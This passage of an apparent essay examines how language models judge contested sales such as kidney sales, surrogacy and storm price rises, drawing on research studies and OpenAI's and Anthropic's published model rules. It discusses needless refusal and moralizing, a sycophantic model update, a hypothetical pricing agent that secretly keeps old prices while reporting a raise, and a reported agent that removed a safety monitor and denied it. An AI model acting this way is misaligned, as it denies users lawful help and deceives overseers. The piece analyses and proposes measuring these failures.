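The models might have looked certain only because they had to choose one patient, so Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers then reworded the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but indecision remained rare.

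A second set of comparisons tested how the models combine several facts about a patient. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. People generally put age first, but some would choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that judged kidney sales this way might base its judgment only on the payment, and not on who pays or how poor the seller is.

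Training open models on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often. However, they were mostly undecided about different pairs than people were.

### Price increases after a storm

The best-known question about fair prices comes from a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. In it, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. About 82 percent of the Canadian respondents called this unfair or very unfair.

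People judge the fairness of a price increase partly by its cause. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) describes a later survey of 72 students in Florida, in which 86 percent thought a price increase unfair when hardship had raised demand, and 69 percent when demand had risen for ordinary reasons. People are more tolerant when a shop's own costs have gone up, as long as the shop does not also widen its markup.

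John Horton put the shovel question to versions of GPT-3 for a paper first drafted in 2023. In a later version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and moved the GPT-3 results to an appendix. They assigned GPT-4 one of six political positions, from socialist to libertarian, and raised the price to $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations.

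The assigned politics strongly affected the ratings. Left-leaning personas called the original increase to $20 unfair or very unfair every time, while conservative and libertarian personas were more accepting. Larger increases drew harsher ratings, and at $100 even a few conservative personas objected. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical.

The original study was probably in GPT-4's training data, so Horton and colleagues also tested less familiar versions. They translated the question into ten languages, changed the product and the occasion, and asked GPT-4 to write scenarios that would produce different answers. Right-leaning personas were generally still more accepting than left-leaning ones. The translated version produced some odd results, such as liberal personas being more lenient than moderate ones.

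Price affected the ratings less than the persona's politics did. Ratings ran from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), and each extra dollar lowered them by 0.004 to 0.009 points, depending on the version. Raising the price from $16 to $100 would therefore lower a rating by about 0.3 to 0.8 points. In the translated version, switching from a moderate to a socialist persona lowered it by 0.6 points at any price.

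These results don't show whether GPT-4 is harsher than people. GPT-4 gave every answer in a political persona, and the original survey did not record its respondents' politics. The survey also covered only one price increase, so GPT-4's answers about larger increases can't be compared with people's. GPT-4 was not completely rigid, since its verdict changed with the price. The experiment is weak evidence about current assistants, because Horton and colleagues used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, for the shovel question, though they used newer models for other experiments in the paper.

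### Paying to punish unfairness

An outsider can show how strongly they object to a deal by giving something up to stop it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a game. One player divides 30 points between themselves and a second player. An observer, who has 10 points, can accept the split or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 played the observer many thousands of times, and more than a thousand adults also played the role.

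All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek R1. For example, if people punished 30 percent of the time, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing about 84 percent of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' rate of punishment jumped between an even split (15–15) and a slightly uneven one (16–14), then stayed high through 20–10. Cost also deterred people more than it deterred the models. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was expensive.

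In these results, models seem to judge harshly and adjust little to circumstances. However, their low sensitivity to how many points they give up is hard to interpret, because models, unlike people, have no use for points. A model's willingness to give up nine of ten points may show only that it treats the loss as fictional.

Asking about emotion may also have inflated some of the differences. In the main study, observers reported how they felt about the split before deciding whether to punish. When Liu and colleagues dropped that question, punishment fell among both people and models, but far more for GPT-3.5. The question raised the odds of punishing by a factor about 86 times as large for GPT-3.5 as for people. Since GPT-3.5's odds in the main study were only about 35 times people's, this rough calculation suggests that it would be no stricter than people without the question. The question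 affected o3-mini about as much as it affected people, so it doesn't explain o3-mini's greater severity.

The game also differs from a repugnant transaction in that the observer is defending the second player, who had no say in the split. A model that punishes readily in the game might still approve of a deal that both parties want.

### Which wrongs models judge more severely

A model may be too severe about some kinds of wrong and too lenient about others. Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and compared their answers with the average ratings of a representative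 American sample.

The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did. They rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap on loyalty. One sanctity item describes a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Nobody is hurt, and the objection is that the act is degrading.

If the pattern extends to sales, whether a model condemns a sale more strongly than people do will depend on why people object to it. The model would be too harsh on a rich patient who buys a kidney cheaply from a poor seller, because people object to the exploitation. It would be too lenient on a sale that people mainly consider degrading, which is how some people see prostitution. A test that averaged over many transactions could find no exaggeration, because the two errors would cancel out. Nobody has tested this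 prediction. Kirgis also warns that his human figures come from a single sample, published in 2015.

#### Forbidden statistics

The clearest case of exaggeration involves a taboo unrelated to money. Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that people strongly committed to racial equality become angry at anyone who uses racial statistics to judge individuals. They called such statistics "forbidden base rates" and explained the anger, like anger at taboo trade-offs, as a defence of something sacred.

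Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a similar taboo about gender. The models first estimated how likely a man or a woman was to be an airline pilot, using the fact that most pilots are men. They then read about "Person X", who was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models condemned this remark, even though Person X had reasoned much as they had.

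People did the same in the original experiment, but less severely. Their median ratings were 3 or 4 on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the remark was. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales, and Claude's was 1. All 840 of Claude's fairness ratings were 1, as were all of its justness ratings.

The models also distinguished less between cases. People objected strongly to the remark about doctors and less to similar remarks about butchers and firefighters. Their disapproval of the remark about construction work was not statistically significant. Both models condemned the remarks about all four jobs. All three forms of exaggeration therefore appear in this one line of research: a harsher average, more uniform answers and a weaker response to circumstances.

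Models that criticized Person X harshly did not always treat Person X harshly. In another version, the models could give Person X some imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who made the remark and 15 cents to one who said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave 14 cents to the first and 15 cents to the second.

Models may not be as severe about contested sales as they are about sexism. Developers have obvious reasons to make their models strict about sexism, but less reason to make them strict about ticket resale or paid surrogacy. Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would judge more harshly than the other model because Anthropic trains it on explicit written principles. The result fits the prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

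### Evidence against exaggeration, and newer models

Most models respond to the circumstances of a moral choice. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one feature of each dilemma at a time, by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family or friends.

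Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted by 8 points for the benefit, 11 for the suffering and 12 for the personal relationship. The models' shifts were about as large as people's, which counts against the idea that models in general apply rules rigidly.

But most models changed their answers the most when the dilemma spelled out the benefit, while people changed theirs the most when it involved someone close. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers on the same dilemmas as people did.

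For kidney sales, this suggests that a model might give too much weight to the number of extra transplants, which made no difference to two thirds of respondents in the American payment experiment. The model would then condemn kidney sales less strongly than people do.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer releases from most companies followed rules more strictly in the original dilemmas. Sensitivity to circumstances fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic but rose in newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

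Other results suggest improvement. In the punishment game, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which reason in writing before answering, took cost into account more than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek V3 did and were closer to people overall. The largest commercial models showed almost no value entanglement, in which a wrong done near an object lowers the model's estimate of the object's price. However, reasoning may not be the cause of the improvement, since Sauter and Schirmer found that switching it on made only marginal differences.

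The Harvard test, the kidney allocation study and the experiments on gender all used models from 2024 or early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Repeating the shovel question on current models would be easy, because Horton and colleagues have published software that runs it on almost any model. A researcher could drop the political personas and ask people about the same four prices. The comparison would show whether a model judges price gouging more harshly than people do, whether it is more certain, and whether its answers depend less on the size of the increase.

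## What assistants do when asked to help

A model's verdict on a price rise after a storm does not determine whether it will help the shop owner write the new price list. People about to make a contested deal usually want help more than a verdict, so how an assistant responds to a request matters at least as much as its opinion.

A couple who live where paid surrogacy is legal might ask an assistant to draft an agreement with a woman who is willing to carry their child for a fee.

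### Four responses to one request

The assistant could respond in four ways:

- It could help, by writing a draft that covers payment, medical costs, decisions during the pregnancy and what happens if someone withdraws.
- It could help with a warning, by adding a caution to the same draft.
- It could only discuss the subject, by explaining what such agreements usually contain without writing any clauses.
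- It could refuse.

Some warnings are more useful than others. A couple who ask for help with a surrogacy contract can act on a warning that a court might not enforce one of the clauses, or that the surrogate should have her own lawyer. Asking them to reflect on whether anyone should pay for a pregnancy is less useful, because they have almost certainly heard the question before. A researcher who simply counted warnings would miss this difference.

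An assistant can also help badly. If it drafts a surrogacy agreement that leaves out half the usual clauses, a couple who have never seen one may not notice what is missing, so they may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

The request might instead come from the surrogate, who wants to know whether the couple's draft protects her. Her message would contain many of the same words, so an assistant that reacted only to the subject would turn her away. She is the person critics of surrogacy most want to protect, and she may be less able than the couple to pay a lawyer.

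### Informing, advising, drafting and acting

Suppose the model leans slightly against paid surrogacy. The effect of that leaning depends on what the user has asked it to do.

If the couple ask whether local courts enforce surrogacy agreements, the model's leaning should not affect its reply, because the answer is in statutes and judgments. A model that exaggerated the legal risk because it leaned against surrogacy would be wrong.

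If users ask whether they should go ahead with a transaction, a moral view may be relevant. They can discount an opinion that the assistant states openly, but they will find it harder to notice that it has listed five risks and one benefit.

An assistant's leaning for or against a transaction can affect the terms it drafts. If it treats surrogacy as potentially exploitative, it might add a clause to a couple's surrogacy contract that lets the surrogate overrule them on medical decisions. The clause may be a good one, but the couple should know that the assistant added it and why.

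The leaning matters most when the assistant acts for users, for example by choosing a surrogacy agency and paying a deposit. Its judgment can then determine whether the deal happens, and a mistake may lose money that nobody can recover. The assistant also deals directly with people who never chose to use it, such as the surrogate.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized it on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) is therefore still a useful guide to the company's approach.

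The 2025 version of the Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules, which come only from the Spec. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers (companies that build products on the models), then those from users. At the bottom are guidelines, which even hints in the context can override. A refusal may therefore have nothing to do with the model's view of surrogacy. If a fertility clinic restricts its chatbot to booking appointments, the chatbot should decline to draft a surrogacy contract, just as the recipe assistant in one of OpenAI's examples declines to discuss sports news.

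Where no higher rule applies, an assistant should assume good intentions and never refuse. In the most relevant example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a response that mentions heavy regulation and strong competition and then provides the plan, and rejects one that opens with ethical questions for the user to consider first. In another example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The assistant should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade their own company's shares, without treating the phrase as a request to break the law.

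Tobacco resembles a repugnant transaction, since willing customers buy a product that some outsiders want to ban. By analogy, the assistant should draft the couple's agreement and can include the practical warnings. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. A lecture on the ethics of surrogacy would resemble the response OpenAI rejects.

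In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It prefers a few fixed rules and a larger number of defaults that users and developers can change. But it accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments.

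Even when a model disapproves of a user's conduct, the 2025 version also bars it from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by reporting the user on its own initiative. The company itself monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

#### Illegal deals

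Some limits apply whatever the user wants. OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate human trafficking or forced labour. Both are clearly harmful because the victim has not consented. The commitment does not stop a model from helping a legal sex worker with her accounts, although her request may use some of the same words as a trafficker's.

A separate rule about content can also affect sexual requests. The 2025 version allows erotica only in certain contexts, so an assistant might decline to write an explicit advertisement because of its wording but still help the same woman with a tax return. Requests that contain nothing explicit are therefore a better test of how assistants treat the sale of sex.

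The assistant must also operate within the law that applies to it, which may depend on where the user and the developer are. It may give neutral facts about activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, but it must not give detailed, actionable steps for carrying them out. Under these rules, an assistant could explain to an American how Iran's kidney market works and why Congress banned sales, but not how to buy a kidney in secret.

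The word "illicit" is ambiguous because people use it for what custom forbids as well as what the law forbids. If it includes what custom forbids, public disapproval alone could make a lawful sale illicit. OpenAI's own example, the manufacture of methamphetamine, fits the narrower, legal meaning better, and the tobacco example also supports that meaning.

Some cases are hard even under the narrower reading. A couple in Germany, where surrogacy is illegal, might ask for help with an agreement in an American state that allows it. The rule about applicable law is based on where the users are, but the rule about illicit activity doesn't specify whose law applies.

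Some users have a lawful aim and an unlawful plan for reaching it. In an example from OpenAI, a patient wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should decline to help with the forgery and offer to help with an appeal. Similarly, if a kidney patient asks how to disguise a payment to a donor as travel expenses, the assistant could decline to help hide the payment, then explain which expenses the patient may lawfully cover and how kidney exchange works.

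#### Arguing about the law

A user may want to change the law rather than make a deal. The 2025 version allows persuasive political writing for a general audience, including a speech supporting a candidate, so a speech for or against paying kidney donors should be acceptable. It forbids messages designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group. An assistant could write a newspaper article in favour of legal surrogacy, but not a letter that exploits one neighbour's insecurities about infertility to win a vote.

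### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version centers on five values: models should be faithful to people's intentions, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. Four of the changes affect contested transactions.

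According to Mowshowitz, the new description of root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing violations of applicable law and the exposure of private information. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though most of the main elements appear in both versions. If a model gives the law more weight, the help it offers will vary more between countries, but those differences will not always match public opinion, as German and Spanish attitudes to surrogacy show.

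On paternalism, OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". The model may raise facts or consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the surrogacy case, the assistant could ask whether the couple have considered what happens if the surrogate changes her mind, but it could not withhold the draft on the grounds that it expects them to regret the arrangement.

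A new default about social norms is harder to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes considering the people affected by the model's work, respecting the social and professional norms that apply, and producing reliable work. The people affected would include the surrogate, even when the couple are the users. But "relevant social norms" could refer to how a professional behaves, in which case the assistant should draft the agreement as a competent lawyer would. It could also refer to which deals a society approves of, in which case widespread disapproval would be a reason to hesitate over a lawful request. The passage on paternalism fits the professional reading better.

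Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the fourth change, the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The woman in Mashhad who asks whether it is wrong to sell her kidney could therefore get a direct answer. If she asks only what price is usual, the assistant should not volunteer an opinion on whether the sale is wrong.

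New guidance on memory also matters because people often keep repugnant transactions private. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. A surrogate would have even more reason to want that protection. The model must also never let preferences it infers from earlier conversations override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If a user once mentioned being Catholic, the assistant should not treat this as an objection when they ask for a surrogacy agreement.

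Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several principles already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. The tobacco example has a similar weakness as a guide to contested transactions, because tobacco is a legal business in most countries and the user asks only for a plan. A request for help with a kidney sale in Iran would show much more clearly how OpenAI wants a model to weigh local law, foreign opinion and the seller's poverty.

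### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's revision has widened this difference, partly because OpenAI removed passages that asked its models to love humanity and be curious.

The two approaches differ in how much the help the couple gets depends on the model's own moral judgment. Under a rule against moralizing, a model that judges surrogacy negatively should still write the draft without comment. A model trained to act from good character has to judge what a good person would do for this couple and this surrogate. It may identify a danger that no rule mentions, such as a surrogate who seems to be under pressure from her husband. But if it judges surrogacy more harshly than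 most people do, that judgment is more likely to affect the help it gives. This is an inference from the style of the documents, and comparing the two companies' models on the same requests would test it.

### Written rules and actual conduct

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and is usually written to be up to three months ahead of what they do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind the text, teach something inconsistent with it, or miss unusual situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new case. Contested sales are probably rarer in training than requests for code or letters, so the last two problems may affect them more than most subjects.

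*SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although the Spec explicitly discouraged this. In a kidney sale, a sycophantic assistant could tell the buyer that an offer of $15,000 is generous and the seller that it is an insult.

Companies also have different reasons to refuse. An earlier update, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, presented one section of the Spec as a complete list of reasons for the company's models to refuse a request. If a model declines to draft a lawful surrogacy agreement and no reason in that section applies, the refusal is an error by OpenAI's own standard. Researchers can therefore test a refusal against a published list without first settling whether surrogacy is wrong.

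#### How often Claude resists its users

The largest record of how an assistant responds to its users' values comes from Anthropic. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) drew on 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation and did not rest mainly on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself then read each conversation and classified how the assistant had responded to the user's values.

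The categories run from strong support to strong resistance. "Reframing", which falls between them, means acknowledging the user's concern while suggesting another way to see it. The table's right-hand column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out the 35.7 percent of conversations in which the classifier detected no user values to respond to.

| Claude's response | Percentage of all 308,210 conversations | Percentage of those with user values |
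|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2 | 43.9 |
| Mild support | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Reframing | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Claude supported users' values about eight times as often as it resisted them. Strong resistance was most typical of conversations in which users valued rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while seeking harmful or explicit material. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

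These figures combine every subject, so they cannot show how Claude treats contested sales. If one conversation in a thousand, or about 308, concerned a contested sale and Claude had refused every such request, the overall rate of strong resistance would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

The categories also differ from the four responses to the couple's request. Strong resistance can mean either refusing or arguing for opposing values, so its frequency is not a refusal rate. A draft with a moral warning might count as mild support, reframing or mild resistance, depending on the wording.

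Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed a user's values, and that these statements were mainly about ethical principles and principles of honesty and knowledge. When it simply helped, its values mostly remained implicit. The users who hear about Claude's ethics are therefore disproportionately those whose values it resists or reframes. A researcher who collected only the moral statements would overestimate how often Claude passes judgment.

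The study has other limits. A Claude model did the classifying, so it may have been biased towards classifying Claude's behaviour as helpful. Human reviewers agreed with the values it extracted in 98.8 percent of the cases they checked, which supports the value labels but doesn't show that the response categories are equally accurate. The conversations are also nearly two years old, and the models are older.

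### Buying and selling for someone else

An assistant that can spend money or set prices needs limits on its actions as well as rules about refusals. The 2025 Spec requires the user and the assistant to agree on a scope, which sets the tasks the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The assistant may not exceed this scope, even if it believes that would benefit the user. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant confirms a $4,000 budget before it books anything.

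A spending limit can leave out a user's moral objections to a purchase. Suppose a user asks for two concert tickets and allows $800. The concert has sold out, but a reseller offers a pair for $700, several times the original price. If resale is legal, an assistant that refused because it disapproved of scalping would be imposing its own morality on the user. But some users would rather miss the concert than pay a scalper, and the assistant can't identify them from the budget. It can ask, though this causes a short delay.

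Setting prices is harder, because customers bear the consequences. Suppose a hardware shop lets an assistant adjust its prices to increase profit, and a snowstorm arrives overnight. Raising the price of shovels seems to follow the instruction, but most people in the Canadian snow-shovel survey thought such an increase unfair, and an owner who has to live among the customers might be dismayed to hear about it from an angry one. OpenAI tells models to assume that users have goals similar to those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid unexpected, lasting results that the user might not have intended.

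The sensible course is for the assistant to tell the owner the likely demand and ask before raising the price. If the owner chooses the higher price and the law allows it, the assistant should follow the instruction. If the assistant kept the old price but reported raising the price, it would be enforcing its own morality and deceiving the owner.

The 2026 revision moves the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Claude Opus's assessment was that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The revision also forbids models from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An assistant that may not arrange an illegal kidney purchase therefore may not have another agent arrange it.

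KIberblick describes one of the new examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The change could indicate fraud, so almost anyone would want the agent to ask. It is less clear whether an agent should ask about a scalper's price or a surrogate's fee, since some users would welcome the question and others would find it insulting.

Real agents don't always stay within their limits. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That incident did not involve a sale, but an agent could similarly mislead an owner who relies on its account of its own pricing.

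### How to measure needless refusal

A test of assistants on contested sales should start with lawful requests and pair each one with an ordinary request of similar difficulty. The surrogacy agreement could go with a contract for a live-in carer, which also involves payment, health and a private home. A licensed sex worker's tax return could go with a masseur's. The difference in refusals between the two groups would then measure the effect of the subject:

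*excess refusal = refusal rate for contested requests − refusal rate for matched ordinary requests.*

Suppose an assistant refuses 12 of 100 contested requests and 2 of 100 ordinary ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. With 1,000 requests in each group and the same refusal rates, the margin would shrink to about 2 points. The requests need to differ in content and wording, because asking one question a thousand times would measure only the response to that question.

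Besides counting refusals, a study could have lawyers who don't know which assistant wrote a draft check it for missing clauses, which would reveal help that is worse than it looks. Other raters could separate practical warnings from moral ones. Each request should come from different parties, such as the couple, the surrogate and an agency, and from places with different laws. A separate set of clearly harmful requests, such as one for help coercing a surrogate, would show whether an assistant with few needless refusals still refuses when it should.

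The researcher should ask for the model's moral judgment in a separate conversation, so that it does not influence the help. If models that judge surrogacy more harshly also write worse surrogacy agreements, their judgments may be affecting their work. If their agreements are as good as those of other models, their developers have prevented this.

The researcher could test assistants that act by simulating the hardware shop over many days and varying the weather, the size of the price increase and the owner's instructions. The researcher would then record whether the assistant raised the price, whether it asked first, and whether it told the owner the truth afterwards.

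## How to tell a contested transaction from a harmful one

Anyone who runs such a test has to decide beforehand which requests are contested and which are clearly harmful. So does a developer who trains a model to treat the two differently. Strength of feeling won't settle it, as the British ratings showed. Four questions work better:

- Consent: did everyone whose body, freedom or rights the deal disposes of agree to it?
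- Outside injury: does the deal seriously injure anyone who is not party to it, or an institution that others depend on?
- Self-protection: can the weaker party understand the terms, refuse them, and get help if something goes wrong?
- Disagreement: do informed people and legal systems persistently disagree about the deal?

Being offended by a deal doesn't count as being affected by it. If it did, every repugnant transaction would fail the consent question, because some outsider always objects.

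The philosopher Debra Satz proposed a similar test in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). She calls a market noxious if it scores badly enough on one or more of four measures: extreme harm to individuals, extreme harm to society, participants who know too little or have others dealing for them, and participants so vulnerable that they would accept almost any terms. She wants to know what is wrong with a market, so she doesn't ask whether people disagree about it.

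A deal is clearly harmful if it seriously injures someone who never agreed to it, or an institution that others depend on. If nobody has clearly shown such an injury and informed people keep disagreeing, the deal is contested. Doubts about whether the weaker party can protect themselves seldom settle whether a deal is harmful or contested, but they affect how far to rely on that party's consent and which safeguards the deal needs. Disagreement cannot excuse a deal imposed on people without their consent. Slavery was harmful even though educated people and whole legal systems disagreed about it for centuries, because it seriously injured people who had never agreed to it.

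### Votes, brides, plasma, kidneys and surrogacy

| Transaction | Consent | Outside injury | Self-protection | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a vote | Buyer and seller only | Yes, to elections | Often weak | Little | Clearly harmful |
| A family selling a bride | Often not the bride's | Yes, to the bride | Very weak | Little | Clearly harmful |
| Paid plasma | Yes | Not shown | Fairly good | Yes | Contested |
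| Selling a kidney | Yes, if informed | Disputed | Depends on the scheme | Yes, though most laws agree | Contested |
| Paid surrogacy | The adults', not the child's | Disputed | Depends on the contract | Yes | Contested |

Vote selling shows that a transaction can be harmful even when both parties consent. Satz quotes the economist James Tobin's remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that voluntary trade in votes benefits both buyer and seller. Everyone else loses, because poor voters would be more likely to sell and political power would become concentrated among the rich. The secret ballot helps prevent this, partly because the buyer can't check how the seller voted and so can't enforce the contract.

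When a family sells a bride, she is not one of the people who agree to the deal. Satz raises the same problem about child labour, where parents make the deal for the child and nobody can be sure that the child benefits. Governments can also make such deals for other people, as when they accept toxic waste for money without asking the people who will live next to it. But in some places a groom's family customarily pays for a marriage that the bride wants. A model that reacted to the word "bride" next to a sum of money would confuse that custom with a sale.

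Plasma is the liquid part of blood, and the body soon replaces it. The United States lets companies pay donors for it, but many countries don't. A donor who regrets selling plasma can stop, whereas a kidney seller cannot get the kidney back. The main worry for people outside the sale is that payment might make the blood supply smaller or less safe, and researchers can check whether it does.

Kidney sales are a hard case for the disagreement question because nearly every country bans them, yet informed people still disagree. Ethicists publish on both sides, and most respondents in the American payment survey supported a regulated scheme. The bans are some evidence of harm, but less than it seems, because they cover careful and careless sales alike, and the American law might even have blocked kidney exchange.

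No child consents to being conceived, so a child's lack of consent can't distinguish surrogacy from any other birth. The useful question is whether surrogacy harms the children. Satz thinks the worry that it does has merit but finds the case for it far from certain.

The questions conflict most sharply over a poor kidney seller. She may understand the operation and want to go ahead, which answers the consent question, but still be unable to refuse a bad price or pay for a doctor afterwards. Someone who puts her safety before her consent may forbid the sale, while someone with the opposite priority will permit it. An independent doctor, a fixed price and guaranteed follow-up care would reduce the conflict, but only where a government can enforce them.

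### Coercion by need

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can’t Buy*, separates two objections that people often run together. One concerns coercion and the other corruption. The coercion argument has two premises:

1. A person's agreement justifies a sale only if the agreement is voluntary.
2. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family does not agree voluntarily, because need forces the decision.

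It follows that the peasant's agreement does not justify the sale.

Critics usually attack the second premise. A review of Sandel's later book from the libertarian Mises Institute imagines a student with a part-time job at McDonald's who is offered $100,000 to quit. He would find the offer very hard to refuse, but nobody has coerced him, because coercion requires a threat. The example is a poor match for the peasant's situation, because the student can decline and still have a job, while the peasant's family is starving. But the review is right that the buyer has threatened nobody, and banning the sale leaves the family as hungry as before.

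Even if both premises are true, the argument applies to only some sales. Sandel accepts that it gives no reason to object when people bargain under fair conditions. About a third of respondents in the inequality experiment wanted to prevent a kidney sale between two well-off people, so they must have had another objection.

Another version of the argument is that sellers may not know what they are agreeing to. In the 1980s Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern for a fee, then fled to Florida with the baby. The Sterns' lawyers argued that she had known what she was agreeing to because she already had children. Sandel replies that bearing a child to keep doesn't teach a woman what it is like to bear one and give it up. He is probably right, but this is a better reason to let surrogates change their minds than to forbid paying them, since an unpaid surrogate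 could be just as surprised by her feelings. Satz similarly argues that people who donate kidneys to relatives without pay may also know too little, and that their families may put them under enormous pressure.

### Inequality and exploitation

Satz's own argument is about how people stand towards each other:

1. Citizens of a democracy should be able to deal with one another as equals, without having to beg or be pushed around.
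2. Some markets depend on one side's desperation, or leave the weaker side with less power than before.

She concludes that society has reason to regulate such markets, and to block those that regulation cannot repair.

*The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, argues that people accept kidney chains and reject kidney sales because they object to inequality, whatever they believe about the meaning of body parts. A chain that had recently linked 60 people gave the rich no advantage, because money couldn't buy a place in it.

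Satz also recognises that inequality between buyer and seller can't be the only thing wrong with selling kidneys. Poor people already work in mines and clean latrines for the rich, who rarely do such work for the poor, and most societies accept this if the pay and conditions are decent.

Her most original argument is that kidney sales can harm people who never sell. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found that in parts of India where kidney selling was common, creditors put more pressure on people who owed them money. Once lenders treat a kidney as security for a loan, a woman who refuses to sell hers may get worse terms or no loan.

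Lenders taking kidneys as security is the best candidate for an injury that kidney sales cause to outsiders, but the argument does not establish one. It assumes that the amount of money available to lend is roughly fixed. Buyers of second homes also price local people out of a village, and few people find that repugnant. Satz calls her own endorsement tentative, partly because a ban harms patients who may die without a kidney. A law could forbid lenders to accept kidneys as security, although a state too weak to stop an illegal organ trade might not be able to enforce that either.

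She also compares an open market, which does badly on all four of her measures, with a system in which the government is the only buyer and allocates kidneys by need. Under the second system, rich patients can no longer outbid poor ones, but in her assessment the other three problems remain, because the sellers may still be poor and badly informed. This fits the American payment survey, where concern about unfairness to other patients best explained the preference for a public buyer. Respondents may have approved of a scheme that solved the patients' problem but left most of the sellers' problems unsolved.

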